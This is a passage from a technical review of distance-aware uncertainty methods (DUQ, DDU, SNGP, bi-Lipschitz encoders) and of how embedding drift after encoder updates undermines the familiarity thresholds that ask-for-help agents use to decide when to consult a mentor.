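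In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) asked whether such special output layers were necessary. Their method, DDU, trains an ordinary classifier with residual blocks and spectral normalization, then fits a multidimensional bell curve to the embeddings of each class. DDU treats an input as unfamiliar if its embedding lies where the combined curves are low. It separately uses the classifier's own probabilities to judge whether an input is ambiguous, such as a handwritten digit that could be a 3 or an 8. In DUQ, by contrast, an ambiguous digit's embedding can fall between two centroids, which makes the digit look as unfamiliar as a photograph of a shoe.

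DUQ and DDU both summarize a class instead of storing individual cases, and summarizing would be risky for an ask-for-help agent. If a class's embeddings form two groups, at 0 and at 10, the fitted bell curve is highest at 5, where there are no examples. The agent would treat a situation there as very familiar although nobody had given advice near it.

### Results of the original tests

Mukhoti and colleagues compared the methods on networks trained to classify small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The score is again the chance, now as a percentage, of telling a random unfamiliar image from a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50. The unfamiliar images came from a set of house-number photographs and two collections of other objects, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks whose predictions are averaged.

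| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 94.4 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| DUQ | 93.7 | 85.9 | 86.8 |
| SNGP | 94.0 | 91.1 | 90.0 |
| DDU | 97.9 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Ensemble of five | 97.7 | 92.1 | 90.1 |

DDU did about as well as the ensemble with a fraction of the computation. DUQ did worse than the ordinary classifier on all three collections, and it has been hard to scale up. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ didn't reach reasonable accuracy on two larger collections until the researchers replaced its gradient penalty with spectral normalization.

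Liu and colleagues also tested SNGP's two changes separately, which gives some idea of how much the limit on distortion contributes. Random guessing would score 0.5 in these tests.

| Familiar data and unfamiliar data | Ordinary network | Spectral normalization only | Gaussian process only | SNGP (both) | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kinds of object; house numbers | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.947 |
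| 100 kinds of object; house numbers | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.812 |
| Requests to a chatbot; off-topic requests | 0.897 | 0.922 | 0.941 | 0.969 | 0.964 |
| Known bacteria; unknown bacteria | 0.640 | 0.658 | 0.654 | 0.672 | 0.671 |

On photographs, spectral normalization alone made no difference, and most of the gain came from the output layer. Spectral normalization helped more with DNA sequences and text. The chatbot used BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, which Liu and colleagues trained further to recognize requests for 150 services. SNGP was the best single model at detecting requests for anything else. This is encouraging for pretrained models, but a dangerous request may differ from a familiar one by only one word, while an off-topic request usually differs in most of its words.

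More recent work still supports using ensembles when computing power is not a constraint. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared a wide range of uncertainty methods on networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Ensembles were among the methods that clearly beat a single ordinary network at flagging images from quite different collections. But the single network was hard to beat at withholding the predictions most likely to be wrong.

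*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, describes DUQ, SNGP and DDU as attractive when speed is critical, but notes that they can't represent several competing explanations of the same data. A single network learns one explanation, while the members of an ensemble may learn different ones, such as "go right" and "get the coin" in CoinRun, and then disagree in situations where those explanations lead to different actions.

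### Shrinking an image breaks the guarantee

The derivation for residual blocks assumes that the output has as many numbers as the input. Image encoders almost always output far fewer, and Smith and colleagues prove that no function from n numbers to fewer than n can be bi-Lipschitz.

Their proof uses topology, but counting points gives the idea. A square with sides of length 1 can hold a grid of about a million points, each at least 0.001 from its neighbors. Suppose an encoder maps the square to a line and multiplies every distance by a factor between 0.35 and 2.6. The million embeddings must then be at least 0.00035 apart, so they take up a stretch of line at least 350 long. But no two points in the square are more than 1.42 apart, so their embeddings can be at most 3.7 apart, and no such encoder can exist.

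Liu and colleagues accept that such networks can't strictly preserve distances, and they consider strict preservation undesirable because it would limit what the network can learn. An encoder may only need to preserve distances between images that actually occur, rather than between all conceivable images. If real images lie on a surface with few dimensions, the theorem does not exclude a compact encoder that is bi-Lipschitz on that surface. But spectral normalization doesn't ensure this, because the derivation no longer applies once the network discards numbers.

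Smith and colleagues looked for a weaker guarantee that might still hold. Networks usually shrink an image by processing it and then keeping, say, every second pixel. If an image consists of alternating black and white columns, keeping every second column can leave only black, the same result as for a completely black image. This step keeps patterns that change slowly across the image, which engineers call low-frequency content. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, a residual block with c below 1 also preserves distances between the low-frequency parts of two images.

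The proof requires the difference between the two images to be mainly low-frequency, before the first block and at every later layer. On small photographs of clothing, this was true for 86% of input differences but only about 18% to 54% of the differences inside the network. The proof's conclusion held more often than this assumption did. The corrections shrank low-frequency differences in every pair tested when c was below 1, as the proof requires, and in 92% to 100% of pairs when c was 3 or 6, which are typical values in practice. But they also did so in 86% to 100% of pairs without spectral normalization, so the normalization may not contribute much to this effect.

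The researchers could also construct failures deliberately. Their program starts with a photograph and changes it in small random steps, removing from each step the part that would move the embedding away from its original value. After many steps, the image has changed a great deal but the embedding has hardly moved. When they inserted filters that removed fine detail after every block, the program could no longer make low-frequency changes without moving the embedding, but the network became much less accurate.

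Fog and darkness change an image smoothly, so their effects should mostly survive averaging, but thin objects are more easily blurred away. For example, if a cable is one pixel wide and 0.5 darker than its background on a scale from 0 to 1, averaging over four pixels across the cable produces a band four pixels wide that is only 0.125 darker. This halves the distance between the images with and without the cable. Averaging over 16 pixels leaves a quarter of the original distance.

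### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Unfamiliar inputs can still be easy to classify, and a network can also make mistakes on inputs that look familiar. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, therefore tested whether these methods give higher uncertainty to wrong predictions. They used photographs with added noise, blur and other damage, and simulated driving scenes in which night fell or rain grew heavier. In the driving scenes, the network had to label every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one.

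| Method | Damaged photographs | Driving scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.782 | 0.854 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.467 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.863 |

In the driving scenes, DDU did slightly worse than guessing and SNGP only matched the ordinary classifier, although Postels and colleagues write that SNGP was the only distance-aware method to beat that classifier consistently. A method with extensive contrastive pretraining classified undamaged photographs most accurately (94.5%) but scored only 0.794 on damaged ones.

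In DDU, Mukhoti and colleagues use density to detect unfamiliar inputs and the classifier's probabilities to detect ambiguous ones. They never meant density to predict errors on its own. But an ask-for-help agent decides whether to ask by distance alone, so it will ask at the wrong times if wrong advice is no farther away than right advice. Gritsai and colleagues did find that embedding distance predicted error in their statistical problem, so the relation evidently depends on the task and the encoder.

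Stronger limits on distortion also did not reliably improve the results. Postels and colleagues suspect the cause is the input distance, since Euclidean distance between pixels means little for images.

### Do small Lipschitz constants cause collapse?

A different objection is that limiting the Lipschitz constant makes collapse worse. Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, base this on a standard result in probability theory. If the coordinates of x follow independent bell curves with standard deviation σ, and f has a single number as output and Lipschitz constant τ, then

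P(|f(x) − average of f| > s) ≤ 2 exp(−s² / 2τ²σ²)

When τ = σ = 1, at most about 2.2% of outputs lie more than 3 units from the average, and reducing τ to 0.1 shrinks that distance to 0.3 units. A smaller τ therefore packs the outputs more tightly, which Zhang and colleagues describe as increased feature collapse.

The formula is correct, but this conclusion doesn't follow from it. If f(x) = 0.1x, every distance is ten times smaller, but different inputs still have different outputs and the order of the distances is unchanged. An agent could divide its familiarity threshold by ten and behave as before. The formula also applies to a single output number, while an embedding has many. If an embedding has 512 independent coordinates, each following a bell curve with standard deviation 1, every coordinate stays close to its average, but two typical embeddings are about 32 apart. Collapse means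 some differences shrink far more than others, and an upper limit on stretching neither causes nor prevents that.

Zhang and colleagues instead propose DDAR, which drops the limit on the encoder. It compares the embedding with a set of learned reference points called prototypes and passes on the similarities. They report that it detects unfamiliar inputs better than earlier single-network methods. They also describe DDAR as preserving distance, but their inequality limits only stretching, so an encoder that gives every input the same embedding would satisfy it. The comparison uses only the angle between an embedding and a prototype, so doubling an embedding's length doesn't change its similarities. The comparison also starts from the embedding, so it can't recover anything the encoder has lost.

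*Density-Softmax* (Bui and Liu, 2024) has a similar gap. The method uses a gradient penalty to limit how much the encoder stretches distances, estimates how common each region of the embedding space is, and makes the classifier less confident in rare regions. Bui and Liu prove that it is distance-aware "on feature space", meaning that its uncertainty rises with distance between embeddings. If the encoder maps a dangerous input onto a familiar embedding, that distance is zero, so the uncertainty does not rise.

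### Setting both limits directly

It is possible to build a network that obeys chosen limits on both sides. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, construct one from a convex function, one whose graph curves upward everywhere like a bowl. The output is

E(x) = q(x) + αx

where q is the gradient of a convex function and has a Lipschitz constant of at most β. When x moves to x′, the gradient of a convex function never moves backwards relative to the direction x′ − x. The term αx moves forwards by α‖x′ − x‖, and q can't cancel any of that. The embeddings are therefore at least α‖x′ − x‖ apart, and at most (α + β)‖x′ − x‖ apart.

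This avoids multiplying the limits on individual layers, which gives a loose limit for the whole network. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi tested how closely several kinds of network could approach a permitted Lipschitz constant of 50 when fitting a function with a sudden jump. Their own network reached 99.9% of the limit, while a network with spectral normalization reached 32.5%.

They also put their network inside DUQ, trained it on photographs of clothing, and tested whether it recognized handwritten digits and letters in various typefaces as unfamiliar. Its score rose from 0.862 to 0.896 for the digits and from 0.900 to 0.964 for the letters, and it classified the clothing slightly more accurately too. But they set α to 0 and β to 3, so the network had no enforced lower limit. The improvement is therefore evidence that the network is better designed, but little evidence about whether preventing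 collapse helps.

The network in this construction must solve a small optimization problem for every input, so it takes roughly ten times as much computation as an ordinary network. In its basic form, it can represent only gradients of convex functions, and its output has as many coordinates as its input. Combining it with other networks can reduce the number of coordinates, but the theorem of Smith and colleagues then applies to the combination.

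### A cable across a corridor

Even if all these difficulties were solved and an encoder satisfied the inequality with factors of 0.35 and 2.6, as ten blocks with c = 0.1 would, it would only preserve whatever input distance the designer chose. For images, this is usually the Euclidean distance between pixel values.

Imagine a robot that sees a corridor in gray images of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. Three changes might occur:

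| Change | Pixel distance | Possible embedding distance |
|---|---|---|
| A cable across the corridor makes 100 pixels darker by 0.5 | √(100 × 0.5²) = 5 | 1.7 to 13 |
| A nail on the floor makes 4 pixels darker by 0.5 | √(4 × 0.5²) = 1 | 0.35 to 2.6 |
| A brighter lamp makes all 10,000 pixels brighter by 0.1 | √(10,000 × 0.1²) = 10 | 3.5 to 26 |

The harmless lamp changes the image twice as much as the cable and ten times as much as the nail. The robot is certain to ask about the cable only if its familiarity threshold is below 1.7. It will then also ask whenever the light changes by 0.05 or more, because that changes the image just as much. If it must be certain to ask about the nail, it has to ask about every light change of 0.01 or more, so in a corridor with windows it will be asking nearly all the time.

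The inequality would allow an encoder to place the cable 13 away and the lamp only 3.5 away. Training might produce such an encoder if cables affected the training task, but then the difference would have been preserved mostly because of the task, with little contribution from the lower limit. If cables never affected the task, the encoder could just as well place the cable at 1.7 and the lamp at 26.

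Liu and colleagues want d to be a "semantic" distance that reflects what an input means. Surface distance can fail to match it, and their example is a sentence whose meaning changes drastically when the word "not" is added. They prove that if embedding distance is at least some factor times surface distance, it is also at least some factor times semantic distance, but the second factor is weaker by exactly the amount of the mismatch. If "the valve is closed" and "the valve is not closed" are 1 apart on the surface and 100 apart in meaning, a factor of 0.35 becomes 0.0035. The ask-for-help guarantee needs one positive factor that works for all pairs, but the mismatch varies from pair to pair, and if it has no upper limit, no such factor exists.

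### A lower limit on pixel distance saves no questions

A formal guarantee can still exist. If the robot follows the advice for an empty corridor and the cable lowers its chance of avoiding catastrophe by 0.5, a constant of L = 0.5/5 = 0.1 is enough for that pair of images. If some finite L works for every pair, the guarantee carries over to the embeddings. The methods can contribute this much to a catastrophe bound, provided the lower factor holds.

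Such an encoder doesn't reduce the number of questions the robot asks, though it was meant to. Suppose a designer wants each mistake to lower the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.001. With L = 0.1, a robot that compares pixels directly can use a threshold of 0.01. A robot that compares embeddings has to use 0.0035, because embeddings farther apart than that may belong to images more than 0.01 apart. If an image is more than 0.01 from every relevant stored case, its embedding is more than 0.0035 from theirs, so both robots ask. Given the same memory, the second robot therefore asks because of unfamiliarity in every situation where the first would, and possibly in others.

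Comparing raw pixels already requires far too many questions because an image contains so many numbers. If real images lie on a surface with few dimensions, the robot needs fewer questions, but this is just as true of a robot that compares raw pixels. An encoder can save questions only by placing images with harmless differences much closer together than images with dangerous differences. A limit on how much the encoder may shrink any pixel difference restricts its ability to do this.

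### Choosing a better input distance

The bi-Lipschitz inequality works for any distance, so a designer can choose one that gives more weight to dangerous differences. Liu and colleagues suggest data augmentation as one way to teach an encoder which changes matter. Adding a standard set of image alterations to a network with a Gaussian process output raised its score on house numbers from 0.964 to 0.978. Also adding spectral normalization did not raise the score further (0.976). But an encoder that learns to ignore changes in brightness may also ignore the difference between daylight and dusk.

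Kinoshita and Toyoizumi offer a more exact version of their network that enforces the limits only for selected inputs. Suppose a car's network receives a camera image and a laser measurement of the gap to the nearest obstacle, and the designer sets the lower factor for the gap to 2. Two situations with the same image and gaps that differ by half a meter then have embeddings at least 1 apart, whatever the training task was. The embedding therefore preserves a dangerous difference in the gap without requiring any record of an accident.

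But this protection applies only while the other inputs stay the same. If the images also differ, their effect on the embedding can cancel the effect of the gap, so two situations with very different gaps can have nearby embeddings. The designer also has to know that the gap matters and have a sensor that measures it. The laser might pass over the cable, so the car would still depend on what the encoder had learned from the camera.

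## What happens to distances when the encoder keeps learning?

If a designer discovers after deployment that a car's encoder misses cables, they can train the encoder further to fix this. Further training moves the embeddings of most inputs, even inputs that have not changed. This movement is called embedding drift. It is a problem for an ask-for-help agent that measures distance with the encoder, because the agent's memory is full of embeddings from the old version.

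*Agentic Episodic Control* (2025) describes an agent with a similar memory. The agent stores the embedding of each state with the action that has earned the most reward there, and later looks up the nearest embedding. If someone retrained the encoder without updating the memory, the agent would be comparing new embeddings with ones from the old encoder.

Stored embeddings become stale when the encoder changes. Recomputing them with the new encoder fixes this, but it can't undo a change in which situations count as near. For example, the new encoder may place two situations close together that the old one kept apart.

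### How far a stale embedding can mislead

Let x be the current situation and x′ a stored one. The agent computed the stored embedding with the old encoder, E_old, and now uses the new one, E_new. The drift of the stored case is

δ = ‖E_new(x′) − E_old(x′)‖

The agent measures the distance m, but the distance that matters is d:

m = ‖E_new(x) − E_old(x′)‖

d = ‖E_new(x) − E_new(x′)‖

By the triangle inequality, the direct route from E_new(x) to E_new(x′) is no longer than the detour through E_old(x′), so d ≤ m + δ. Similarly, the direct route from E_new(x) to E_old(x′) is no longer than the detour through E_new(x′), so m ≤ d + δ. The measured distance can therefore be wrong by up to δ in either direction.

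The agent can be sure that d is at most the familiarity threshold ε only if m is at most ε − δ. With a threshold of 0.2 and a drift of 0.15, it may treat a situation as familiar only if the measured distance is 0.05 or less. If δ equals ε, the measured distance must be zero, and if δ is larger than ε, the agent can't safely treat any situation as familiar.

With a smaller threshold, the agent also asks more questions about unfamiliar situations. Reducing the threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 multiplies the limit on these questions by 4ⁿ for n coordinates, which is 16 for two and about a trillion for twenty. The agent needs an upper limit on δ that holds for every stored case it relies on, because if it used the average δ, some cases would drift more than the threshold allows for.

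Stale embeddings can cause harm even when the new encoder is as good as the old one. Suppose all embeddings lie on a circle of radius 1, and further training rotates the circle by 10°. All distances among re-embedded points stay the same, but each point is now 2 sin 5°, or about 0.17, from its stale embedding.

Suppose the old encoder places a wet road at 0° and a dry road at 10°. They are 0.17 apart, so an agent with a threshold of 0.1 would not use advice about the dry road on the wet one. After the update, the wet road is at 10°, where the agent stored the dry road. The agent finds a match at distance zero and drives as if the road were dry. When it reaches the dry road, now at 20°, it finds nothing within 0.1 and asks a question the mentor has already answered.

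Real updates can turn embeddings further than this. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) measured how much a language model's representations of real places that were not in the training data drifted while it learned facts about invented places. Drift, defined as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the old and new representations, rose to about 5% when the invented places had random codes for names, and to about 11% when their names resembled those of real cities. These figures correspond to turns of about 18° and 27°, which move a vector of length 1 by about 0.32 and 0.47.

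The model also forgot more about real places when the new names resembled theirs. With 10,000 invented facts, accuracy on the real places fell by 10.3 percentage points when the invented names were city-like and by 2.1 when they were random codes. If robot encoders behave similarly, training on a new hazard will cause more disturbance to stored situations that resemble the hazard than to those that don't, and the similar situations are the ones an agent is most likely to consult when it meets the hazard.

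Replacing the encoder with a separately trained one can make the old embeddings useless for comparison with new ones. *λ-Orthogonality Regularization for Compatible Representation Learning* (2025) reports a test in which embeddings from a new image encoder were used to search stored embeddings from an old one. The searches scored 0.4 and 0.8 on two sets of photographs, compared with 71.8 and 74.1 when the new encoder had also embedded the stored photographs.

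### When situations merge

Re-embedding fixes the rotation example completely, but it can't restore a difference that the encoder no longer records. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) treats a network's internal representation as a sum of directions, one for each feature of the input. Training on a new task can turn these directions or change their lengths. Retraining the layers that use a direction restores the lost performance if the direction has only turned, but later layers can't recover what was lost if it has come to overlap with others or has faded while overlapping with them.

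In the simplified model, a feature that never occurs in the new task stays the same because the training loss doesn't affect it. With weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, the unused feature fades. A car that trains for months on dry roads could lose its wet-road feature this way.

Fading harms distances sooner than it harms a classifier, because a classifier can magnify a small difference. Once the feature has faded until wet and dry versions of a street are only 0.05 apart, an agent with a threshold of 0.1 will use dry-road advice on the wet street, even if it has just re-embedded its entire memory.

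Some evidence of such merging comes from image classifiers. *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which the margins between old classes shrank as a network learned new ones, and the new classes' representations at first overlapped heavily with those of the old classes.

In *Geometry of Forgetting*, Kazanskii (2026) measured how far each image's embedding moved during each pass through the training data. In a test with handwritten digits, movement peaked whenever the network started a new task, and forgetting peaked one pass later. Ranking images by how far their embeddings moved placed a forgotten image above a remembered one 70% to 77% of the time on three sets of images, but only 51% of the time on a fourth, which is about as good as guessing. Large movement is therefore a useful warning of forgetting in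 some settings, but small movement doesn't show that an encoder has kept everything.

### Old thresholds lose their guarantee

Suppose an update halves every embedding distance and the agent re-embeds its memory. The order of the distances stays the same, but a threshold of 0.1 now accepts pairs of situations that used to be 0.2 apart. Advice borrowed from one situation for use in another can then do twice as much harm as the designer allowed for.

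Conformal calibration fails after an update for a related reason. It requires the scores of new and recorded hazards to be comparable, and scores from different encoders may not be comparable. The designer has to rescore the recorded hazards with the new encoder and choose a new threshold, using hazards that were not used to train that encoder. This again requires the original recordings.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review, lists a new encoder among the changes that can invalidate an earlier calibration. It reports little direct evidence on how to automatically re-certify systems that are continuously updated. It recommends testing each update on a fixed set of scenarios, then running it without full control of the robot, and keeping the previous version so engineers can revert to it. It also notes that studies of forgetting in world models measure task success, which doesn't show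 whether a robot still behaves safely.

No study appears to have tested how embedding drift affects a bound on catastrophe risk. The evidence on remedies for drift comes from image classification and search engines, where a stale embedding leads to a wrong label or a poor search result.

### Freezing the encoder

A frozen encoder has no drift, and for some years this was hard to improve on. Yu, Twardowski and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning*, trained networks on a series of tasks, each with new kinds of bird or flower, without keeping earlier images. The network stored one average embedding for each kind and classified a new image by the nearest average. After six tasks, average accuracy was:

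| Treatment of the encoder | Birds | Flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen after the first task | 50.3% | 76.9% |
| Trained further | 37.4% | 29.1% |
| Trained further, with drift compensation | 49.3% | 35.3% |
| Trained further, with important weights held back | 54.2% | 79.6% |
| Both measures | 56.4% | 83.9% |

Only the networks that limited changes to important weights did better than the frozen ones.

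Freezing the encoder works less well if it was trained on little data beforehand. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (Xu and Krawczyk, 2026) compared methods on 100 kinds of object, learned ten at a time from scratch. Two methods that typically keep the encoder frozen reached final accuracies of 34.9% and 32.4%, while the paper's own method, which keeps training the encoder, reached 50.6%.

A frozen encoder's embeddings also move when the images change. Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues (2025), in *NEO*, added heavy noise to photographs and found that much of the resulting movement was the same for all of them. Subtracting the average of recent embeddings corrected for this shared movement. For damaged photographs in general, this raised one classifier's accuracy from 55.6% to 59.2% after 64 images. The correction could be risky for an ask-for-help agent. Fog over a whole route may also shift every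 embedding in a similar way, and subtracting that shift would make foggy roads look like clear ones.

### Keeping the raw inputs

The most direct remedy for stale embeddings is to store the original inputs and re-embed them after each update, which reduces δ to zero for every stored case.

Most agents would need only modest computing time and storage to re-embed their stored cases. Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, gives two estimates for re-embedding a million items, one of under an hour on a single graphics processor and another of about 100 hours, and an ask-for-help agent may have far fewer cases than that. A million uncompressed color images of 128 by 128 pixels take up about 49 gigabytes. But some encoders need more than the current image. The one that Agrawal and colleagues use also takes in a latent carried over from earlier steps, so re-embedding a case would require the recording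 that led up to it. Privacy rules may also forbid keeping images of patients or passers-by.

The proof by Plaut and colleagues assumes a fixed distance, but its main steps still work when the encoder changes. Suppose the agent uses K versions of the encoder during a run, and its default learner doesn't depend on any of them. The loss from each mistake is then at most ε times the Lipschitz constant of the current version, so the bound on regret holds with the largest of the K constants. The limit on questions about unfamiliar situations grows at most K-fold, because in the worst case nothing the agent meets under a new encoder is near any of the old cases.

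An agent without the raw inputs can get the same guarantee by emptying its memory every time the encoder is updated and asking again. In the earlier example of a run of 10⁸ steps with one coordinate, the agent asked at most about 10,000 questions per action because of unfamiliarity, and about a million at random. Ten versions of the encoder would raise the number asked because of unfamiliarity to at most 100,000, so emptying the memory would be practical there. With more coordinates, it could require a very large number of questions.

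Neither method helps if the new encoder has merged two situations that require different actions, because the bound then fails even when the memory is up to date.

### Estimating the drift

If the old inputs are gone, the designer can try to work out where their embeddings would be now. As Xu and Krawczyk note in *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2026), nobody can compute the true positions without the old data. Semantic drift compensation, the method that Yu and colleagues introduced, estimates them from the movement of new data:

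1. Embed the new task's images with the old encoder.
2. Train the encoder on the new task and embed the same images again. The difference between the two embeddings of image i is its drift vector δᵢ.
3. For each stored point p, average the drift vectors, giving image i the weight wᵢ = exp(−‖zᵢ − p‖² / 2σ²), where zᵢ is its old embedding and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Add this average to p.

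The method assumes that neighbors move together. If the new images near a stored point all moved 0.1 to the right, the method moves the stored point 0.1 to the right too. If the stored point should have moved 0.1 to the left, the correction doubles its error from 0.1 to 0.2. Yu and colleagues measured the drift on the bird images and found that the method corrected only part of it.

Later methods learn a map from old embeddings to new ones. Xu and Krawczyk train two maps, one in each direction, while the encoder is still learning. They penalize any change in an embedding after it is mapped there and back. On the 100 kinds of object, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 13.5 percentage points with their method and 34.8 with semantic drift compensation.

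They also prove that moving the stored statistics doesn't change a choice between two classes as long as the errors in the moved averages and spreads are small enough compared with the margin between the classes. An ask-for-help agent would need a similar guarantee, so if r is the error that remains after correction, the agent's threshold has to shrink to ε − r.

The remaining error, r, is hard to know. Xu and Krawczyk could measure it because they still had the old images, and for 90 old classes it was smaller on average than with two earlier methods. But an agent with the old images could simply embed them again. Their figures also describe the average of each class, which can be in the right place even when the one dangerous situation in the class is not.

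A robot can't reliably detect stale embeddings from its own prediction errors. The safety filter in *When World Models Lie* (2026) becomes more cautious as the difference between predicted and observed embeddings grows, much as an agent should lower its threshold as its encoder drifts. But this difference measures how well the world model predicts, and if the encoder and the predictor have learned together, the predictions can be accurate even when every stored embedding is stale.

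### Making new embeddings fit the old ones

Search engines have the same problem on a larger scale, with up to billions of stored embeddings. Shen and colleagues proposed backward-compatible training in 2020 to avoid recomputing them all. They trained the new encoder with an extra loss based on the old model's classifier, so that the new embeddings could be compared directly with the stored ones.

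*Learning Along the Arrow of Time* (2025) defines compatibility as getting search results on the old embeddings that are at least as good as before. This measures overall performance and doesn't limit the error in any one distance, so compatibility is too weak for a safety guarantee.

Learned adapters leave the new encoder unchanged and translate its output into the old space. Vejendla trained small adapters on 20,000 items embedded by both encoders. For each search, Vejendla took the ten items that the new encoder alone would have found and counted how many still turned up. Without an adapter, the average was 59–72% on three collections of text, which is surprisingly high given the near-zero scores in the photograph test. The best adapter raised it to 98–99%. When the old encoder was a much simpler type of model, the best adapter reached only 71.5%.

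The remaining failures are a concern for safety. They mostly involved names that were rare in the adapter's training data and items on the boundary between two topics. Dangerous situations are often rare too, and an agent most needs accurate distances near boundaries. Vejendla also did not test a chain of adapters over several updates. By the triangle inequality, the errors of successive updates can add up, so ten updates with an error of 0.02 each could use up a threshold of 0.2.

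Methods that imitate the old encoder also copy its mistakes. Yang, Liu and Zhao (2026) point out in *VIBRA* that a new encoder that matched the old one perfectly would return the same search results, including the wrong ones. They instead use several other encoders to help train the new one to find the items that people would consider relevant. The share of searches with a correct first result was on average 6.5 percentage points higher than with the old model.

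Improving the encoder can't separate two stored embeddings that are already identical. In the example of two corridors with a hole on different sides, the old encoder gave both corridors the same embedding. Even if the new encoder captures which side the hole is on, its embedding of the current corridor is equally far from both stored cases, so we can't use distance to tell which advice applies.

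### Learning about a new hazard

The same limit applies to any attempt to teach an encoder a new distinction while keeping drift small. Suppose the old encoder gives a corridor the same embedding with and without a cable, and an update moves each embedding by at most δ. The two new embeddings are then at most 2δ apart. To separate them by more than ε, the update has to move at least one of them by more than ε/2. If ε is 0.1, separating them by 1 requires moving at least one by 0.5, or five times ε. A stored case that has drifted that far is useless until the agent embeds it again.

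Methods that hold embeddings in place during training must therefore still let them change to reflect the new hazard. Kazanskii adds a penalty λ‖z − z̃‖² for each replayed input, where z̃ is the embedding stored when the input entered memory and z is the current one. In the test with handwritten digits, this reduced average forgetting from 32.7% to 24.0%. But if z̃ is the same for the images with and without the cable, the penalty pulls their current embeddings back together.

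AnySafe lets a user specify a new danger with a picture and without retraining, but only if the existing embedding separates that danger from safe situations. If it doesn't, a frozen encoder can't learn the distinction.

One way out is to leave the old encoder alone and add a second one, like the separate safety encoder in the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues. They did not test it with a memory of advice, but the effect on distances is easy to work out. If d₁ is the distance between two situations in the old embedding and d₂ their distance in the new one, joining the two lists of numbers gives

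d = √(d₁² + d₂²)

This distance is never smaller than d₁, so adding the second encoder can't bring any two situations closer together, and a Lipschitz constant that was large enough before is still large enough. If the images with and without the cable are 0 apart in the old embedding and 1 apart in the new one, their combined distance is 1.

The agent still needs the new coordinates for its stored cases. It can compute them from raw inputs, or delete the affected cases and ask the mentor again. Extra coordinates also lead to more questions, so if a designer added an encoder for every newly discovered hazard, the agent would eventually ask the mentor almost all the time.
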